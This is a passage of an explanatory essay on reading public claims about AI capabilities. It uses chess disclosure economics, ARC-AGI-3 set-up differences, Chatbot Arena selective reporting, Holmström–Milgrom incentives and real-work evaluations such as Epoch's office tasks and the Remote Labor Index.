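One assumption is that disclosure costs nothing. Suppose instead that publishing costs a developer as much as a gain of 350 rating points is worth. The developer at 2600 still publishes, because it gains 400 points over the assumed average. The average for the other four then falls to 2100. The developer at 2400 would gain only 300 points by publishing, so it stays silent, and its silence looks the same as that of the developer at 1800. If publishing cost the equivalent of 450 points, even the best developer would not publish, and silence would reveal nothing.

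Customers also have to care about chess. If a higher rating would not make them pay more or think better of the company, developers gain nothing by publishing one, and even a little expense or effort is enough to keep them all quiet. Finally, customers must believe that the developer knows its model's rating, because a company that has never tested its model at chess has nothing to report.

The argument applies well to the strength that models already have. A company whose current model played at 2700 could prove it with the 32 games of the Princeton test, which would cost $480 at $15 a game. Even a small interest in the publicity would be reason enough to run the test.

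Users can also reveal existing abilities, whatever the developer wants. In January, a blogger, Kenny, was still watching language models struggle with *NetHack*, a difficult dungeon game in which death is permanent. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra won on 21 September at its third attempt, after 37,140 turns, apparently the first recorded win by a language model. The model wrote its own software for playing and could consult the game's source code. Kenny wrote none of the code, and OpenAI had not announced the ability. The special prompt in *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* had also passed from one amateur to another.

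If a hundred enthusiasts each had an independent 3% chance of finding a prompt that unlocked grandmaster play, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of them would find it. The lack of any such report is therefore good evidence that no model on sale can already play at this level.

But the commercial argument is about what a model could do after a kind of training that no developer has announced. A developer can't prove that for $480, because it would have to do the training, using staff and computing power that could have served paying customers. Outsiders can't do the training either, because they don't have the leading models' parameters. So Grossman and Milgrom's argument, which is strong when disclosure is cheap, helps little with the question in dispute.

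### Training on chess or working it out from the rules

A discussion on LessWrong, an internet forum where many AI researchers write, raised a different doubt about what a showpiece would prove. The discussion, *What is the most impressive game LLMs can play well?*, dates from the time of OpenAI's o1 and o3 models. The person who started it remembered the fast progress of game-playing programs about five years earlier and could not think of a case where language models had taken it further. They asked whether adding o3 to the existing programs for StarCraft, Go or chess would make them much better.

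The best answer anyone offered was *Diplomacy*, a board game of negotiation and betrayal for which Meta had built a strong player with the help of a language model. The questioner was not satisfied, because players have to talk to one another. A program therefore needs a chatbot to play properly, and success did not necessarily mean better strategy or planning. Somebody else asked for the least impressive game that models struggled with, and a rumour came up in the same discussion that they were bad at noughts and crosses.

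When one participant cited language models' poor results against an opponent that moves at random, another questioned the test. A model trained to continue game records may play worse after senseless moves because it has learned to associate them with weak players. OpenAI's own chess data make this plausible, since the rating filter would have left few games with such moves. This possibility is a reason for caution about GPT-4o's many draws against a random player, but it explains less about the results of models that also lost to chess engines.

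One participant in the discussion saw no reason why a transformer could not learn chess from a large supply of engine-scored positions, but did not find that very interesting. They wanted to know whether a language model had absorbed enough general reasoning to play well "the hard way", by understanding the rules and thinking the game through.

The two sides of the chess dispute are often addressing different questions. Defenders of the commercial explanation say a developer could train a model to play well, while critics such as Gary Marcus want to know whether the model can reason about a stable set of rules. A grandmaster-level Gemini trained on millions of Stockfish evaluations would prove the defenders right without answering the critics' question.

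*Generalization or Memorization?* (Tang, 2026) gives a reason to keep the questions apart. Tang trained KinGPT, a very small network with 25 million parameters, only on positions paired with their best moves. It beat two chess-trained language models, with three and four billion parameters, on chess puzzles. KinGPT's training data contained no sentences about chess, so a good puzzle score evidently doesn't require the sort of understanding people associate with language.

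But the "hard way" is a demanding standard. People become grandmasters by studying openings, solving thousands of puzzles and having stronger players correct their mistakes, not just by reading the rules and thinking. A fair comparison would allow a model some chess training, though there is no agreement on how much.

### What would separate the two positions

One commenter in the LessWrong discussion argued that if language models had not won by 2030, the approach would probably turn out to be limited. Like the earlier inference from silence, this overlooks the possibility that companies may still have little commercial reason to train models for chess.

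On the forecasting site Manifold, where people bet play money, *Will a large language model beat a super grandmaster playing chess* pays out if a model beats a player rated above 2700 by the end of 2028. The price was 67% in an earlier copy of the page and had dropped to 42% by the time the page showed 2,172 traders. The price alone doesn't show why. Traders may have become less confident in the models, or they may equally have decided that developers won't train for chess or that no top grandmaster will play a serious game.

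The best evidence would be an attempt announced in advance. A developer would say that it was training a general model for chess, report what it spent, and publish the result even if it failed. Without the announcement, the company could keep a failure private. Either a success or a failure would be far stronger evidence than another year without news. Suppose an announced attempt would succeed 90% of the time if the task is easy and 10% of the time if it is hard. Someone who initially thought "easy" and "hard" equally likely would put the probability of "easy" at 10% after a failure and 90% after a success.

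To count as a success, the model should reach about 2700 on the Lichess scale with its tools switched off, and its scores on other work should not fall. Estimating its rating to within 100 points would take about 50 games against opponents of similar strength, which would cost only about $750 if each game cost as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Google is the most likely company to try, given its public interest in chess. A large prize might tempt the others. It would also make a lack of attempts more informative, because it would be hard to explain why a developer that could easily win $50 million did not try.

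General models may also reach grandmaster strength as a by-product of better reasoning, before anyone makes a special effort to improve their chess. That would refute the claim that language models face a fixed limit at chess, but it would not show that a developer could have reached that level cheaply in 2026.

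## How to read a public claim about what a model can do

Most people learn what a model can do from a number in a headline. One number can mean very little without its context, as when two chess tests rated Gemini 3.1 Pro more than a thousand points apart. Six questions help to judge such a claim:

1. Who chose the tasks?
2. Who ran the test?
3. What set-up did the model have, and how much did the run cost?
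4. How many attempts went unreported?
5. Is the tested model the one on sale?
6. Does the skill carry over to work that nobody trained the model for?

A score can be perfectly accurate and still mislead someone who doesn't know the answers.

### GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of small, unfamiliar games. Players get no instructions and have to work out both the rules and the goal. Leading models had scored under 1% in March, when the non-profit ARC Prize launched the test. But the perfect score came from a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. With the standard set-up, the same model scored 70.3%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

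ARC Prize, rather than OpenAI, chose the games and ran the official test, which counts in favour of the result. It reports scores only on tasks it keeps hidden, which reduces the risk that a model has already trained on them, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Hiding the games isn't a complete safeguard, because a model that runs on its developer's servers has to receive each game to play it, and the developer could then see the game. ARC Prize takes sponsorship from five AI developers, but it has appointed an academic panel to audit its testing.

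The score depends on how many actions a model takes compared with a human baseline, so solutions that take more actions score lower. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Excluding people who gave up makes the baseline harder to beat. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%, so a score of 100% is far above what an ordinary person achieves at these games.

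The two set-ups differ mainly in what the model retains. In the standard one, a model loses its private reasoning between moves and keeps only the notes it selected to carry forward. OpenAI's version preserves the reasoning and summarises the older parts of a long game when space runs out. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores and total costs at six levels of reasoning effort.

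| Reasoning effort | Score, standard set-up | Score, OpenAI's set-up | Rounded cost, standard set-up | Rounded cost, OpenAI's set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

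Memory helped far more than extra reasoning did. With reasoning effort set to none, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's set-up, 34 points above its best standard result. The runs with memory were also cheaper, presumably because the model didn't have to work out the game again on every turn.

Every run in the table cost more than $10,000, and in July 2026 ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* showed only systems that cost less than that to run. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the run that scored 99.9% cost as much as roughly 1,470 human attempts.

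### Which of the two scores to use

OpenAI had argued for its own set-up before GPT-6 existed. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% on the test puzzled the company because the model had solved open problems in mathematics. The official software discarded the model's reasoning after every move, and it dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. On the public practice games, preserving the reasoning and summarising old moves raised the model's score from 13.3% to 38.3%.

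ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out such company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder. Both positions are reasonable. Customers want to know what the product can do, and OpenAI says ChatGPT and Codex use these two settings. Anyone comparing companies needs every model tested under the same conditions.

Under the standard conditions, Faisal puts GPT-6.2 Astra behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 81.2%. Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with Google's own settings and 49.8% without them.

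The worst errors come from comparing a score from a developer's own set-up with one from the standard set-up. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that many people compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the first came from OpenAI's set-up and the second from the standard one. The Next Web, which published the article, had made the same comparison in its launch coverage. With both models on the standard set-up, the gain was about 55 points rather than 92.

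ARC Prize's own summary table lists 100.00% for GPT-6.2 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in the same column without stating the set-up, which makes the comparison easy to misread. Launch-day figures can also change. According to Constantin, OpenAI revised five of its published metrics after GPT-6 Astra came out.

With the standard set-up, the best score rose from under 1% to about 80% in eight months. That is still remarkable progress.

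### Attempts, training and other work

Selective reporting matters little in this case. ARC Prize published six results for GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's set-up, and the lowest was 96.7%, so quoting the best one added about three points. Customers could also buy the model, though few would pay thousands of dollars for a run.

It is harder to find out whether OpenAI trained its models for games of this kind. Neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize has published evidence that it did. The jump from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 took only two months, which fits either targeted training or a general improvement in handling long tasks. Google and Anthropic reached similar scores soon afterwards, but all three companies could have trained for the same famous test or made the same kind of general progress.

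Outside teams openly prepare for this format. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a contest entry that scored 75.56% with an open model running for nine hours on a single graphics card. The system did not train on the test games. It saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs to files, and for part of the run it used a version of the model with extra reinforcement learning. A large developer could also prepare a model for unfamiliar games without seeing the hidden ones. This would not be dishonest, but it would make the score weaker evidence that the model can handle tasks nobody prepared it for.

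ARC Prize says that GPT-6 Astra's result does not make it an artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, was still impressed. During the games, the model wrote compact notes on where objects were, what the controls did and which moves it planned. Marcus had said that language models lack this kind of explicit record, and he called the result vindicating because the notes came close to one. But he wanted to know how robust the ability was, and expected plenty of problems with open-ended tasks. He also complained that enthusiasts had been given early access to the model and sceptics had not, so the first reviews came from people already inclined to favour it.

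### Why effort moves to what somebody measures

A developer can raise a test score at its customers' expense without cheating. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed how a reward for one task can draw effort away from another. In a simple version of their model, an employee spends effort *t*₁ on one task and *t*₂ on another. The employer pays α₁ and α₂ per unit of effort on each, and C is what the total effort costs the employee, who chooses *t*₁ and *t*₂ to maximise

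α₁*t*₁ + α₂*t*₂ − C(*t*₁ + *t*₂)

An extra hour is equally tiring on either task, so the employee will work on both only if they pay the same. An employer that can't measure the second task can't pay for it, so α₂ is zero and even a small bonus for the first task will lead the employee to put all their effort there. Holmström and Milgrom gave the example of teachers paid according to their pupils' test scores, who may stop encouraging curiosity. If the unmeasured task matters enough, the employer can do better by paying a flat wage and no bonus, provided the employee is willing to do some work without one.

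For a developer, the bonus is the attention that comes with a high score. Suppose a developer has 100 units of effort to divide between a famous test and everything else, and the value of each to users is the square root of the effort spent on it. An even split gives users √50 + √50, or 14.1. Putting everything into the test gives them √100, or 10. The total value to users falls by almost a third, even though the part the test measures rises from 7.1 to 10.

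Transfer can reverse this. Suppose each unit spent on the test also helps other work as much as half a unit spent directly on that work. Putting everything into the test then gives √100 + √50, or 17.1, while the even split gives √50 + √75, or 15.7. Training for a test can therefore be good for users, but only if enough of the skill carries over.

The comparison with an employee isn't exact. Customers notice how well a model does their own work, even if no public test measures it, and they can move to a competitor. That puts pressure on developers to make coding agents useful in practice, but much less pressure to improve skills that few people pay for.

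### Chatbot Arena and Llama 4

Chatbot Arena ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warned that models might overfit to the format and subjects popular with its voters.

A month after that warning, Meta released its Llama 4 models, one of which reached second place in the Arena. But visitors had voted on an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the one people could download. The downloadable version ranked far lower once the Arena added it. The Arena's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer. Meta said it experiments with many custom versions, and one of its executives denied a separate rumour that the company had trained on test sets.

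Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 models in the Arena before releasing Llama 4. The paper examined data on 243 models and about two million votes, and concluded that a few large companies could test many variants at once and publish only the best.

This can raise a company's score even if the variants are all equally good. If each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest of 27 ratings will be about 20 points too high on average, because the largest of 27 draws from a normal distribution lies about two standard deviations above the mean. With three variants, the limit Singh and colleagues suggest, the excess would be eight or nine points. New votes after the release should gradually remove this excess, but not the advantage of choosing the variant that best suits the voters' taste, which may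 differ from what a paying customer needs.

Companies can also learn from the votes. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models (which anybody can download) together received less than a third. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

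The Arena's operators disputed several of the paper's figures. They said they had announced private testing in 2024, that it was open to every developer, and that it was not unfair if some companies chose to submit more models than others. Singh and colleagues call the policy undisclosed, and believe their questions helped prompt a public statement in December 2024. Several of them worked for Cohere, a developer with models in the ranking, as the paper acknowledges. Their stake is a good reason to check their estimates of how much data each company received, but it has no bearing on the problem with choosing the best of many hidden scores.

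Publishing the number of attempts does much to solve the problem of selective reporting. OpenAI's 372 mathematical results are easier to judge because the company said it had tried about 4,000 problems. When a company reports one Arena rating and withholds 26 others, outsiders lack the information to correct for the selection.

### Epoch's own office work

Real work is a better check on whether a skill carries over, because the person who needs the result cares little about test scores. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 Epoch AI, which runs the chess puzzle test, gave six models 11 tasks based on work at its office, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch AI graded the results by the standards it applies to its employees.

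GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) still calls this a failed task. Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it, and someone has to find and fix the mistakes. The models may also have met the easier requirements and missed the ones that take up most of an expert's time.

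In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but gave them too few tokens to finish, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Epoch had made much the same mistake in its own chess test, where it mixed up unfinished answers and wrong ones until outside auditors noticed.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models in the November round met the staff standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single number for general capability can hide such differences. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives an earlier example. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the index and set a record of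 170 in mathematics, but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering.

GPT-6.2 Astra also came first in another test of professional work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, used 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and trading. They chose fields in which they expect the best models to be most valuable, and left out others such as government and real estate. They rated GPT-6.2 Astra poor at software engineering, even though it came first. A company that needs chip designers and a small research institute could reasonably disagree about which model is better.

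The finding that no model met the standard on any task also depends on which tasks Epoch included. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. Dropping tasks that models can do keeps a test informative, but it also guarantees that the remaining tasks look difficult.

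### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents can do paid freelance work, such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with what a paid professional produced for the same project, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 2.5% for the best agent at the index's launch in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort.

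The index has 240 projects, so these percentages correspond to 6, 38 and 99 successes. With that many projects, luck could move the latest score by about six points either way, far too little to account for the rise. Some of the improvement came from the stronger agent software that the Center for AI Safety paired with the newer models. Anthropic published the 41.3% in its launch announcement. A developer's own figure deserves a little less weight than one from the index's creators, but the model's human-graded lead on Epoch's tasks makes a high score believable.

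The same model scores 97.72% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's summary table. The games have clear goals and respond immediately to every move, while a freelance client may want an animation that looks right and give no feedback until the end. A client who doesn't know which projects will fail has to check them all, so automating 41% of projects saves less than 41% of the effort.

The gap between public tests and commercial work also appears in programming. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested models on ten tasks from companies' private code, including billing and tax calculations. The best model, Fable 5.1, solved 38.8%. Ten tasks are too few to represent software engineering as a whole, but the model could not have memorised the solutions from the public internet.

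Missing scores deserve attention too. OpenAI gave no result for GPT-6 Astra on GDPval, its own test of economically valuable work, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article about the model's two ARC-AGI-3 scores. A company can easily run its own test, so leaving out the score is more suspicious than lacking an impressive chess result, which would take a new training project. The GDPval result may have been disappointing, or OpenAI may have decided that the test was out of date, but one missing score can't show which.

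### When a claim makes a model look too weak

The same questions help with claims that a model can't do something. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which could easily have been taken as proof that it couldn't learn new games. Later results showed that much of this failure came from how people had set the model up. In August, *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reported that an agent built on GPT-5.6 had won all 183 levels of the 25 public games. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, a smaller model, scored 96.42 with the help of manuals that the GPT-5.6 agent had written. Anyone can practise on the public games, so these scores are not comparable with official results on hidden ones.

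Free and cheap products can also make a company's models look weaker than they are, as ChatGPT's voice mode did. To find out what the company's best model can do, a person would have to pay for it and turn up the reasoning effort.

Even the best model on sale may be less capable than one its developer has not released. OpenAI proved the Navier–Stokes result with an unreleased model, so anyone who judged the company's abilities that week by its public products would have underestimated them. This matters most for forecasts and safety planning, where people need to know what is about to become available. It matters less to customers, who can't buy an unreleased model.

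Single failures mislead readers most often, partly because people share the funny ones. A screenshot shows that a failure can happen, but not how often it does. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion or so weekly users asked one question a week and the model gave an absurd answer once in a million times, it would still give 1,200 absurd answers a week, more than enough to fill a social media feed.

Repeating the attempt is the obvious remedy. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, the chance that it fails n times in a row is

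(1 − p)ⁿ

After one failure, a model's success rate could still be as high as 95%, if we rule out only rates that would produce that result less than one time in twenty. Ten failures in a row lower the limit to 26%, but only for the model, prompt and tools tested. Ten failures with GPT-4o's original chess prompt, for example, would have been poor evidence about its play with Dynomight's better one.
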